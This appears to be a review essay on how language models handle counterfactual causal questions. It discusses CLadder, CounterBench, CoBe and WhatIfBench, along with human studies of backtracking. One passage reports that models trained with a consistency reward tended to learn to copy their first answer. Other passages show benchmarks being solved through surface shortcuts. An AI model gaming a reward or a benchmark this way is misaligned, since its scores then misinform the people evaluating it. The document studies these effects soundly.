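1. Abduction. Wrenk happens only if Scud does, Scud only if Praf does, and Praf only if Vank does. All of them must have happened, so the probability of Vank rises from 0.6 to 1.
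2. Action. Set Praf to "no" and delete the rule that Vank causes Praf. Vank still happened.
3. Prediction. Without Praf there is no Scud, and without Scud there is no Spog, so there is no Klep. The answer is no.

Wrenk disappears too, even though we observed it, because it is downstream of Praf.

Abduction doesn't change the answer here, because Vank can affect Klep only through Praf. Without Praf, it doesn't matter whether Vank happened. If we added a rule that Vank can also cause Klep by itself, Klep would certainly have happened without Praf, because the observation shows that Vank happened. Someone who skipped abduction would put the chance of Klep at 0.6.

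### CLadder, the forerunner

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known test with stated causal rules. The program generates yes-or-no questions on all three of Pearl's levels. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph and a formal query. A causal engine computes the answer, and a template turns the graph and query into English.

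Many of the questions give probabilities and ask, for example, whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. Others involve no chance. In one, a man blowing out a candle and the candle having wax together cause a dark room. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if the man had not blown the candle out. A version that defies common sense replaces blowing out the candle with having a brother.

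In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested models released between 2023 and 2026. They also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, using only surface features such as the question's length, some of the probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
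|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 84.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7 | 94.0 |

The forest did so well because CLadder's questions contain patterns that reveal the answer. For questions about the average effect of a treatment, comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients almost always gives the right answer in CLadder. In general, that comparison is not enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Questions about one type of statistical bias are even easier, because the answer depends only on whether the question contains "affect" or "not affect".

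Clarke and colleagues argue that language models probably use such patterns too, because they have seen CLadder questions in training. Four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64% all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. Frontier models also did surprisingly well when information was missing from the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the scores of five of them by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, and they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when some or all of the probabilities were removed. Yet trivial changes could make a model fail. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but was almost always wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

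This is good evidence that a high overall score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the best models don't reason. Some answers follow from the graph alone, since changing one cause of an event can't affect a separate cause of it. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore also beat chance without the probabilities. On the counterfactuals that involve no randomness, the forest scored no better than chance, while the two models with reasoning on got about 94% right. The shortcuts available to the forest cannot explain that result, although training on CLadder might have taught the models subtler ones.

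### CounterBench

CounterBench covers only counterfactual questions. Half of the answers are "yes" and half are "no". The number of events in a question ranges from five to nine, which gives five levels of difficulty with 240 questions each. There are 200 backdoor questions and 250 of each of the other types:

| Type | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Basic | Would Y happen without X? |
| Joint | Would Y happen without X and without another event, V? |
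| Nested | Suppose X does not happen. Given that, suppose V does not happen either. Would Y happen? |
| Conditional | We observed V. Would Y happen without X? |
| Backdoor | Would Y happen without X, if V is a cause of X and also affects Y by another route? |

Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference took four hours to answer 200 of the questions and averaged 97.75%. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did no better than chance when given only the question. Some didn't vary their answers; GPT-4o mini, for example, gave the same answer to every question in each of the first four types.

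Two longer prompts helped. CausalCoT, which comes from the CLadder study, asks a model to extract the causal graph, classify the question, write it formally and then solve it. Chen and colleagues' own method, CoIn, has five stages:

1. Extract the causal graph and the stated facts.
2. Infer what else must have been true (abduction).
3. Apply the hypothetical change.
4. Work forwards, each time choosing an event whose causes are already known.
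5. Go back and check every value against the rules.

| Accuracy (%) | Question only | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

With CausalCoT, 86% of the errors came from working out the consequences rather than from misreading the graph. In one example, Nuv causes Druk, the *absence* of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk is enough to set off a chain ending in Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would happen without Nuv. The correct answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens, then Skrim, then Wrox. A model using CausalCoT missed the negation in the rule for Plog, concluded that Plog would not happen, and answered "no". With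 CoIn, it wrote out each rule as a logical formula and answered correctly.

CoIn's prompt also includes several worked examples, which may account for part of its advantage. The examples show a model how to interpret the rules as well as how to reason with them. This matters because in ordinary English "Vank causes Praf" doesn't mean that Praf can happen only if Vank does.

#### Current models and a puzzling result

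Clarke and colleagues tested newer models on CounterBench, prompting them for one-word answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% with reasoning off and 52.1% with it on. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to a similar test.

GPT-5.6 Sol can probably do this logic, since GPT-4o got it right 89% of the time with a better prompt. A model that can do the logic would still score about 50% if it interpreted "causes" differently or gave the same answer to every question. The result shows that the models are unreliable on these questions as worded, but not why.

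A random forest using surface features scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so this test also has patterns that give away the answer. For example, if every event needs all of its listed causes, removing one event prevents everything downstream of it, and the answer must be "no". A "yes" answer usually requires a "not" or an "or" in the rules, as in the question about Wrox. A model could do fairly well just by looking for those words.

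### Code with a hidden variable

Vashishtha and colleagues count CounterBench among the tests that need no abduction, which is true of the question about Klep even though it includes an observation. They also wrote word problems that, like their programs, contain a hidden number. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an undisclosed fee per tray. The total is $353.88, and the question is what 11 trays would have cost.

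1. Abduction. Six trays cost $408, or $350.88 after the discount. The remaining $3.00 is the fee for six trays, so the fee is $0.50 each.
2. Action. Change the number of trays to 11 and keep the fee at $0.50.
3. Prediction. Eleven trays cost $748, or $643.28 after the discount. Adding $5.50 in fees gives $648.78.

GPT-4o solved 93.1% of these problems when the hidden amount was stated and 68.6% when it was not. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.1% and 82.2%, respectively.

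In the programming questions, the observation sometimes leaves several possibilities open. Suppose a program multiplies the input by a hidden whole number from 1 to 6, divides by 6 and returns the remainder. If an input of 2 returned 4, the hidden number could be 2 or 5. An input of 3 would then have returned 0 or 3, so a complete answer must list both. Vashishtha and colleagues report how often models gave exactly the right set of answers and a score that gives partial credit.

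#### Two ways of training

The study compared two ways of teaching small Qwen2.5 models to answer such questions. In supervised training, the models imitated solutions written by a larger reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, they attempted the questions and received a reward only when their set of answers was exactly right. Both methods trained the models only on short programs with if-else branches. The tests also included longer programs, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with "while" loops, which repeat a step as long as a condition holds.

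| Exactly right (%) | Same kind as in training | Longer programs | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| After supervised training | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| The larger model it imitated | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |

Supervised training brought models close to the larger model's score on familiar programs, but they gained almost none of its ability with loops. Reinforcement learning transferred better, including to word problems like Ravi's, even though the models had trained only on code. Supervised training did not improve results on the word problems.

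The contrast is less sharp than the paper's summary suggests. Supervised training did help with longer programs and with three hidden numbers. On familiar programs, the smallest model scored 44.4% after supervised training but 20.2% after reinforcement learning. The best result for loops was only 10.5%, from the 3-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

To see where the reasoning went wrong, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade each solution from 1 to 5 for planning, which meant using the observed output to find the hidden number and then applying it to the new input, and for execution, which meant doing the calculations correctly. Larger Qwen models executed better but did not plan better. Reinforcement learning produced the best plans.

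However, under the grading instructions, solutions that started by trying every possible hidden number received the lowest planning mark. Trying every number and keeping those that fit the observation is a valid way to do abduction, especially when there are few candidates. The planning grades may therefore understate how well the larger models did abduction.

### Which stage fails most?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided the work differently. They took 11 existing datasets covering text, images, mathematics and code, and tested four stages:

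1. identifying the causal variables;
2. drawing the causal graph;
3. identifying what the question changes;
4. working out the consequences.

At each stage, the model received the correct results of the earlier stages, so a mistake at one stage could not cause mistakes at later ones. In the paper's example, a student had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. Study time is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

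Drawing the graph was easy, with scores mostly above 90 out of 100, and the models were generally good at identifying the change. They had more trouble finding the mediator in the first stage and working out the consequences in the fourth. The averages below give each of the 11 datasets equal weight:

| Average score (0–100) | Finding the mediator | Predicting the new mediator | Predicting the new outcome |
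|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9 | not averaged | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8 | not averaged | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.6 | 55.9 | 49.3 |

The weakest point varies by model. Llama 4 Scout's was clearly predicting the outcome, even when it was given the correct graph. GPT-5 was slightly worse at finding the mediator than at predicting the outcome, and Gemini performed about the same on both.

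Some of the mediator errors may be reasonable disagreements. When a person runs a marathon and collapses, the expected mediator is dehydration, and the answer "overexertion" was marked wrong. None of the four stages isolates abduction, which means using an observed outcome to infer hidden facts about a particular case. The datasets include arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, where there is no hidden fact to infer. The low outcome scores show that models struggle to follow a change through a causal graph, but they provide little evidence about whether models can perform abduction.

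### Changing a question and changing it back

All these tests need someone to supply the correct answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed double counterfactual consistency, a check that needs no supplied answers. Like WIQA's consistency measures, it compares a model's answers with one another. The model answers a question, changes the question and answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and third answers should match.

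Suppose a box holds six eggs and Sam buys three boxes. How many eggs does he have?

| | Three boxes | Five boxes | Three boxes again | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 18 | 30 | 18 | Yes |
| Adds instead of multiplying | 9 | 11 | 9 | Yes |
| Forgets to undo the change | 18 | 30 | 30 | No |

For each question, the score is 1 if the first and third answers match and 0 otherwise. A model that always added instead of multiplying would get every question wrong and still score 100%. A model that answered "9" to everything would also score 100%, since the method never checks the middle answer.

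Lin and colleagues regard this independence from accuracy as an advantage, because it separates causal reasoning from knowing the right answer. But a model can be consistent without causal reasoning if it copies its first answer, which is easy because it normally writes all three answers in a single response. When the researchers trained models with consistency as the reward, they had to stop early to keep the models from learning to copy. They suggest that where copying is a serious risk, each step could be a separate response, with the model shown only the previous answer.

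Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which they interpret as a sign of memorised answers. On CruxEval, a set of questions about short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. On harder competition mathematics, accuracy and consistency were both low.

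Memorisation is only one possible explanation for the gap on GSM8K. In the failures that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, the model had not undone its own change properly. A model that can solve a problem and predict the effect of a change might still fail because it wrote the third question badly.

The method was more useful for choosing answers. Lin and colleagues had models try again until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved results on GSM8K problems with an added conditional statement that changed the solution, but made little difference on the original problems. Only the Llama models benefited on altered CruxEval programs. Worked examples in the prompt disrupted the Qwen models' usual way of reasoning, and these models did better on the altered GSM8K problems with instructions alone.

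### Can a model trained on text reach the third level?

Some researchers doubt that better training or prompting could ever be enough. Their argument uses the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, and has three steps:

1. A language model learns from text that it passively observes, so its training data belong to Pearl's first level, association.
2. According to the theorem, data from the first level almost never determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
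3. Therefore no increase in the amount of text or the size of the model will let it answer those questions reliably.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses a well-known correlation to illustrate the problem. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person. A causal model in which chocolate produces laureates can fit these figures as well as one in which a country's wealth increases both. More figures of the same kind would not show which model is right.

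But they also find what they call a "loop hole" in the argument. The theorem applies when no causal assumptions are available, and text is full of them. A researcher could learn how altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places, while a language model can learn this from a Wikipedia sentence saying that higher places are colder because of their altitude. That sentence is an observation about text, but it also states a causal fact about the world.

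Zečević and colleagues still conclude that language models "cannot be causal". They suggest that a model that answers a causal question correctly is reciting a causal fact from its training text, and they call such a model a causal parrot. They associate understanding with learning from physical measurements rather than from reading about them. This standard seems too strict. Most people have never analysed the data on smoking and cancer, but we don't usually say that they fail to understand that smoking causes cancer. Zečević and colleagues themselves define a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from.

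#### What kind of text would be enough?

The second step of the argument is correct for data whose variables are things like treatment and recovery. The first step is weak because text contains more than reports of which things occur together. Medical journals describe trials, which are interventions, textbooks describe mechanisms, and novels and court judgments contain many explicit counterfactuals.

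Reports of interventions alone would not be enough to reach the third level. The two hospital populations described earlier had identical records and trial results but different answers about a treated patient who recovered, so a language model could not infer the right answer even from every trial report on the drug. It could infer the answer from a textbook sentence stating that the drug never harms anyone, if the sentence were true. The theorem doesn't prevent a model from learning and using such a sentence.

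The theorem applies even less to tests like CounterBench, where the question includes the causal rules and the model only has to work out what follows from them. A model's score on these tests is therefore not evidence for the argument from the theorem or against the theorem itself.

Success at counterfactual inference from stated rules counts against the idea that models only recite causal facts, because a model that did so should do worse when the facts are unfamiliar. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on CLadder questions that defy common sense and 94.2% on the easy ones, though shortcuts may have helped with both. Vashishtha and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On their short if-else programs, o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers 76.2% of the time. A random generator produced the programs, so o4-mini could not have relied on memorized facts about the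 world to predict what they would return.

These results don't show that a model can find the right causal rules on its own. Text contains both true and false causal claims, and a model has to distinguish between them. For some questions, such as whether a new drug harms a few of the people who take it, the answer may not be in any text yet.

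## Causal tests of free-text edits and explanations

CounterBench and similar tests state their causal rules, so a program can work out the right answers. Free text is harder to grade because ordinary writing leaves many causes unstated and a good answer can take many forms. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to grade free text by its causal content instead of its wording. In CoBe (Raghavan and colleagues), a model rewrites a short passage after one event changes. In WhatIfBench (Wang and colleagues), a model explains what would have followed from a larger change, such as a historical event turning out differently.

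### CoBe: which events should change?

In one CoBe passage, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on his drive to the observatory. On the night of a rare comet, he drives in silence, and thick clouds hide the comet. The model has to rewrite the passage as if he had listened to classical music. In the expected answer, the clouds still roll in, because music has no effect on the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the correlation as a cause and wrote that he had a clear sky and a brilliant view.

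CoBe contains 2,377 passages, of which 1,007 are public. They average 38 words and cover seven fields, including medicine, engineering and finance. Raghavan and colleagues wrote a core set by hand, removed passages with ambiguous causes, and used language models to produce variations, which they checked. Because many passages are versions of the same original, the test is less varied than its size suggests.

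The passages have six kinds of causal structure:

| Structure | How the events are related | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each event leads to the next | 50.6% |
| Collider | Two events contribute to a third | 23.9% |
| Hybrid | A mixture of the other structures | 11.1% |
| Fork | One event has two separate effects | 5.7% |
| Correlated | Two events go together but neither causes the other | 4.8% |
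| Diamond | One event has two effects, which both lead to a fourth event | 3.8% |

Each question comes in three phrasings. One asks the model to rewrite the text "based on what would have happened instead" had some event occurred, and the other two are close paraphrases. The grading then looks for five types of error:

1. Changing an event that is not downstream of the altered one, such as the weather in the comet story.
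2. Leaving a downstream event as it was. If rain cancels Timmy's soccer practice because the field is too wet, badminton practice should go ahead, since badminton courts are usually indoors.
3. Using the wrong connecting word. In one passage a heatwave overheats a server room, and the question supposes that the temperature had not spiked. Qwen 7B wrote that the room stayed cool "due to" the heatwave, where it needed "despite".
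4. Moving a quantity in the wrong direction. If a studio had released its film online on the same day as in cinemas, the box office should take less than the original $150 million.
5. Failing to keep hidden background facts fixed. Sato walks east across the Brooklyn Bridge at 8 am, facing the sun. At 6 pm the sun would be behind her, but Llama 3 8B had her face the sunset.

One error of any type makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that passed each of three independent checks 82% of the time would pass all three only 55% of the time.

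| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 48.5 |
| Phi-4 | 43.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6 |

The most common error was changing events that were not downstream of the edit. Among the three largest models, GPT made the most mistakes with quantities, Claude had trouble keeping hidden facts fixed, and Gemini altered earlier events slightly more often. Models did worse on diamond and fork causal structures, where one change has to spread along two branches, although CoBe has only about 90 diamond passages.

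Gemma 27B came within four points of Claude despite being far smaller. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not be enough to solve the problem. That may be right, but the gap could also be narrow because the large models often interpret the question differently from the graders, or because many good answers from every model are marked wrong.

#### An alternative to TimeTravel

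Raghavan and colleagues designed CoBe partly in response to TimeTravel. They object that TimeTravel's stories are too simple, that crowdworkers rather than experts wrote its reference endings, and that it scores a rewrite by its BLEU overlap with a single correct answer. The last objection is not quite accurate, because TimeTravel uses three references for each test story and Qin and colleagues also collected human ratings. But a good rewrite still gets a lower BLEU score if its wording differs from the references.

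CoBe accepts any wording that gets the facts right. For a passage about Lisa reading a novel during a flight delay, Gemini wrote three alternative versions in which she watches a film, and the judge accepted them all. But the judge is instructed to treat a missing fact like a changed one, so a model that summarised a passage and dropped an irrelevant detail could fail. A rewrite may remove a downstream event, though, even if the model never works out what would have happened instead.

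### How reliable is CoBe's judge?

Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. It ranked last among the three largest models, so it did not obviously favour its own answers, but Raghavan and colleagues report no scores from a second judge to check this.

They did compare the judge with people. Three expert raters marked the same 100 answers, all from one model, as valid or invalid, and were unanimous on 65. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters' majority vote served as the correct verdict.

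The judge disagreed with the majority on 23 answers. It rejected 21 that the majority accepted, and accepted two that the majority rejected. Together with its reported precision of 95.8%, this is enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority accepted | 46 | 21 | 67 |
| Human majority rejected | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

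On this sample, the model scored 48% according to the judge and 67% according to people. If the judge is equally strict with every model, a model whose answers always satisfied the human majority would score only about 69% on CoBe. A rough correction would raise GPT-5.4-Pro's 55.7% to between 70% and 80%, depending on which of the judge's error rates stays constant. The estimate can't be more precise because the sample has only 100 answers from one model.

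Raghavan and colleagues think the judge was often right and the human raters wrong. Some of the disputed answers needed specialised knowledge, for example about how a reaction proceeds without a catalyst. Others had misplaced connecting words or ambiguous phrasing, which the raters tended to forgive. A chemistry mistake is a better reason to reject an answer than an awkward "because" if readers can still tell what caused what, since the test is supposed to measure causal reasoning.

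They also point out that the judge's agreement with the majority vote (a kappa of 0.55) was higher than the raters' agreement with one another, but a majority vote is easier to agree with because it smooths out individual quirks. The judge agreed slightly less with individual raters than the raters did with each other. Its kappas with the three raters were 0.42, 0.57 and 0.39, averaging 0.46, while the three pairs of raters averaged 0.52.

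The comparison also doesn't show whether people interpret CoBe's questions as its designers do, because the raters were instructed to reject any answer that altered events not downstream of the change. In one worked example, a hawk catches a mouse under clear skies, which leaves a wolf hungry. An answer that fed the wolf by making the skies cloudy was marked wrong because it changed prior events.

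### Rewriting an earlier cause

The rule matters most for passages like this one. A steel alloy's exceptionally high carbon content makes its internal structure brittle, and the alloy fractures during forging. What would have happened if it had not fractured?

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the carbon content was within optimal limits, so the steel was ductile and did not fracture. In CoBe's answer, the carbon is still high and the structure still brittle, and *despite this* the alloy did not fracture. CoBe's answer is correct by Pearl's method, because the intervention changes the fracture and leaves upstream events, including the carbon content, as they were.

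Claude's answer is an example of backtracking, which explains the supposed change by altering its earlier causes. It would be a poor answer to a question about the effects of the alloy surviving, but the passage ends with the fracture, so there are no effects to work out. Under CoBe's reading, the model can only negate the final clause and change "consequently" to "despite this". Claude's version would be more informative for a reader who wants to know how the alloy could have survived.

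The same thing happens in a passage where faulty wiring and uncomfortable seats give an audience a terrible time. The question supposes that the audience had an excellent time. Claude repaired the wiring and made the seats comfortable, but CoBe requires both faults to remain.

CoBe's overall count of this error type includes both such cases and ones like the comet story, where a model changes something that the altered event neither causes nor depends on. The two kinds should have separate scores, because only the first can plausibly be defended as a different interpretation of the question.

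#### What people do

Psychologists have studied backtracking with a version of Pearl's firing squad. Anne blows a whistle, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Bob and Chuck always obey the whistle, and either shot alone would have killed Dan. The question is whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot.

On Pearl's theory, Dan would still have died if Bob had not shot, because removing Bob's shot does not change Anne's signal, so Chuck shoots. Hiddleston's rival theory, published in 2005, preserves the causal laws and changes as little else as possible. If Bob always obeys, he would have held his fire only if Anne had not signalled. Then Chuck would not have shot either, and Dan would have lived.

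The evidence is mixed on which theory people follow. In a 2005 study by Sloman and Lagnado, about 80% of participants gave the answers Pearl's theory predicts to abstract questions with this structure. Rips reported in 2010 that people's answers about mechanical devices fit neither theory well but came closer to Hiddleston's.

*Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences* (Edwards and Rips, 2012) found that a small change in wording affects how people answer counterfactual questions. In the study, 32 students read about devices with four linked components and were asked which components would have operated if a certain one "had not operated" or "had failed". When the question was about upstream components, 65% of explanations backtracked to an earlier cause with "had not operated", compared with 32% with "had failed". "Failed" suggests that the component itself was broken, so there is no need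 to look for an earlier cause. The students were also reluctant to break a link that always works, but willing to break one that works only most of the time.

CoBe's question about the alloy resembles the "had not operated" wording because it gives no reason for the change. The passage also doesn't say whether brittle steel always fractures. Someone who assumes it does has good reason to change the carbon.

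*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) showed that the order of the questions matters too. The study asked 320 people about a device with the same layout as the firing squad, in which component A drives B and C, which drive D. Everyone considered what would have happened if B's state had been different. Half answered about A first and D last, and the other half did the reverse.

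| Order of questions | Answers fit Hiddleston's theory | Answers fit Pearl's theory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

People who had to consider the cause first were more than twice as likely to backtrack consistently. About half the participants fit neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people reason about one part of a system at a time and don't check whether their answers fit together.

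CoBe's passages often start with a cause and end with its effect. A person or a left-to-right model rewriting the alloy passage reaches the carbon content before the fracture, much like the participants who answered about A first. The task itself may therefore encourage backtracking, though nobody seems to have tested this by reversing the order of the sentences.

#### One reasoner, two readings

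People may be able to treat a counterfactual as either an intervention or an observation. *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (Lucas and Kemp, 2015) describes a person who cooks bacon, sets off a smoke alarm and disturbs the neighbours. If the alarm had not sounded, would the person still have cooked bacon? One can imagine that somebody disabled the alarm, which is an intervention, or that it was simply silent, which is an observation and some evidence that there was no bacon.

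Their model also has a stability setting, which controls how far background conditions carry over from the actual world. In their example, the person cooks bacon with probability 0.9, and the alarm responds to bacon with probability 0.9. If stability is 0.5, each background condition has an even chance of keeping its actual value and otherwise gets a new random one. The chance of bacon in the imagined world and the chance that the alarm would respond to it are then both 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

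If somebody disabled the alarm, the chance of bacon stays at 0.95. If the alarm was merely silent, there are two possibilities:

- no bacon, with probability 0.05;
- bacon but an unresponsive alarm, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.

The chance of bacon is therefore 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49. Pearl's method corresponds to an intervention with a stability of 1, which makes the bacon certain. Lucas and Kemp report that the more flexible model predicts people's judgments better than Pearl's does, including in four of Rips's experiments.

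In *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), Navarre, Quillien and colleagues reanalysed the answers from Gerstenberg's 320 participants. They compared models that backtrack with models that intervene, and models that include memory of earlier answers with models that treat each question separately. The best model combined backtracking with memory, and it predicted answers better than Pearl's model even on experimental conditions left out of the fitting.

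On their account, people always backtrack, but often only as far as an unmentioned cause. For example, someone may suppose that Bob didn't shoot because he ignored the whistle. Anne's signal then stays the same, so the answer looks like an intervention. This is an attractive explanation for why people seem to switch between methods, but it makes the two theories harder to tell apart. The comparison also rests on one experiment with abstract devices.

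Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann also argue that intervention cannot account for all counterfactuals, and that people's need to explain the supposed event affects which of its causes they change. These studies make it hard to treat every altered cause in CoBe as a failure of reasoning. But they don't show that backtracking is the usual reading. When Gerstenberg and colleagues asked about effects first, more than four times as many people fit Pearl's theory as fit Hiddleston's.

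#### Two consistent sets of rules

The formal treatment by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that backtracking can also be rigorous. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) presents backtracking as a way to respect the causal laws, since every equation stays in force. In Claude's alloy story, the rule that brittle steel breaks under high pressure still holds, while CoBe's story makes an exception to it.

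Whether a counterfactual is defined by intervention or by closeness can decide what counts as a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. If we intervene to stop Billy's throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, so his throw was not a cause. But suppose that in the closest situation where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. Then the bottle doesn't break, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage. Theories based on closeness, like Lewis's, allow this result, while interventions in ordinary causal models rule it out.

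#### The case for keeping the past fixed

The bottle example favours CoBe's rule, since hardly anyone would blame Billy. Raghavan and colleagues make a similar point with a medical passage in which a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation, and the staff find everything in order. The model has to rewrite the passage so that the surgeon recommends physiotherapy instead, to produce a training case about reporting bad decisions. Claude removed the fracture, so physiotherapy became a sensible choice and the staff had nothing to report. CoBe's version keeps the fracture, and the baffled staff report the decision to the hospital's medical board.

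The fixed past is clearly the more useful reading here. To judge whether a decision was a mistake, or to settle a question of legal responsibility, we have to hold the circumstances of the decision constant. Lewis thought this was the standard way to understand counterfactuals.

Raghavan and colleagues also argue that the grammar of their questions makes the meaning clear, because "would have" normally signals a counterfactual. Scores hardly varied between the three phrasings, which they take as evidence that the models did not misread the question. But the phrasings are so similar that a model inclined to backtrack would probably do so with all three. A better check would state the intervention outright, for example by asking what would have happened if the same brittle alloy had somehow held together.

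They say they want to test how models respond to ordinary requests from people without technical training, so it matters how such people would interpret those requests. In the surgeon's case, most would probably want the fracture to stay, but it is less clear that they would want the brittle steel to remain without an explanation.

### Are CoBe's own answers right?

Some of CoBe's marking decisions are open to question even if we accept its rule.

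In one CoBe question, Alonso is bad at backgammon but rolls good dice and wins. The question supposes that he had been good at the game and lost. Claude explained the loss by giving him bad dice. CoBe marks this wrong because skill and luck are independent, and its answer key suggests he could have lost to "a really brilliant opponent". The rule does require the dice to stay the same, because they help cause the result. But inventing a brilliant opponent also changes an earlier cause, one the passage never mentioned, which is the kind of backtracking that Navarre and colleagues describe.

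In one CoBe item, a narrator who is going to a family ceremony in the morning hears that parking near the temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. The model has to edit the text so that parking is abundant all morning. GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. CoBe marks this wrong because a morning ceremony would require leaving before sunrise anyway. That requirement isn't in the passage, and the obvious reason for leaving early is the parking, so GPT's answer seems at least as good as the official one. The request also doesn't use any of CoBe's three standard phrasings, and its grammar doesn't mark the change as counterfactual.

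One question in CoBe describes a gymnast who holds an iron cross on the rings for four seconds and then lands her dismount to wild cheers, and asks what would have happened if she had held it for three minutes. Gemini described her trembling through an impossible feat and then landing the dismount. According to CoBe, she must fail because the record is about 40 seconds, and its sample answer has her tear a muscle and collapse. But the premise is that she achieved the impossible hold, and whatever gave her the strength for that might have left her able to land. Both endings are therefore reasonable guesses.

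The paper includes these three among its ten or so examples because they illustrate errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often the answer key is doubtful. The comet and surgeon examples are much clearer. In both, the model's answer would mislead someone who asked the question for a practical reason.

### WhatIfBench: grading an explanation

CoBe's passages are short enough for someone to list what should change, but Wang and colleagues chose questions for which no such list exists. They started with 611 candidates from public websites and kept 220, of which 113 are about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both.

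GPT-5.4 turns the answer into a graph of causal arrows, and the process metric, which makes up half of the final score, is the share of arrows that pass. An arrow passes only if the answer states both of the claims it joins and makes the link between them clear. The judge must reject an arrow if seeing the connection would require outside knowledge. If an answer said that a drought ruined the harvest and bread became expensive, without connecting the two, an arrow between them should fail. An arrow should pass if the answer stated plainly that the Moon drifted closer because smartphones never caught on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric does not establish real-world truth.

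The other half, the rubric metric, covers the answer as a whole. Each question has its own list of criteria, and the judge scores every one from 1 to 10:

rubric metric = total of the scores / (10 × number of criteria)

One question was what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. An answer predicted a modest military benefit and a larger social one. It scored 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for a total of 25/50, or 50%. A major factual error limits the average to 6 out of 10, but a clearly stated false claim can still earn credit through the process metric.

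Wang and colleagues also ran the same models on IfQA, with its questions about false premises, and on CounterBench:

| Score (%) | Process | Rubric | WhatIfBench final | IfQA | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
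| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

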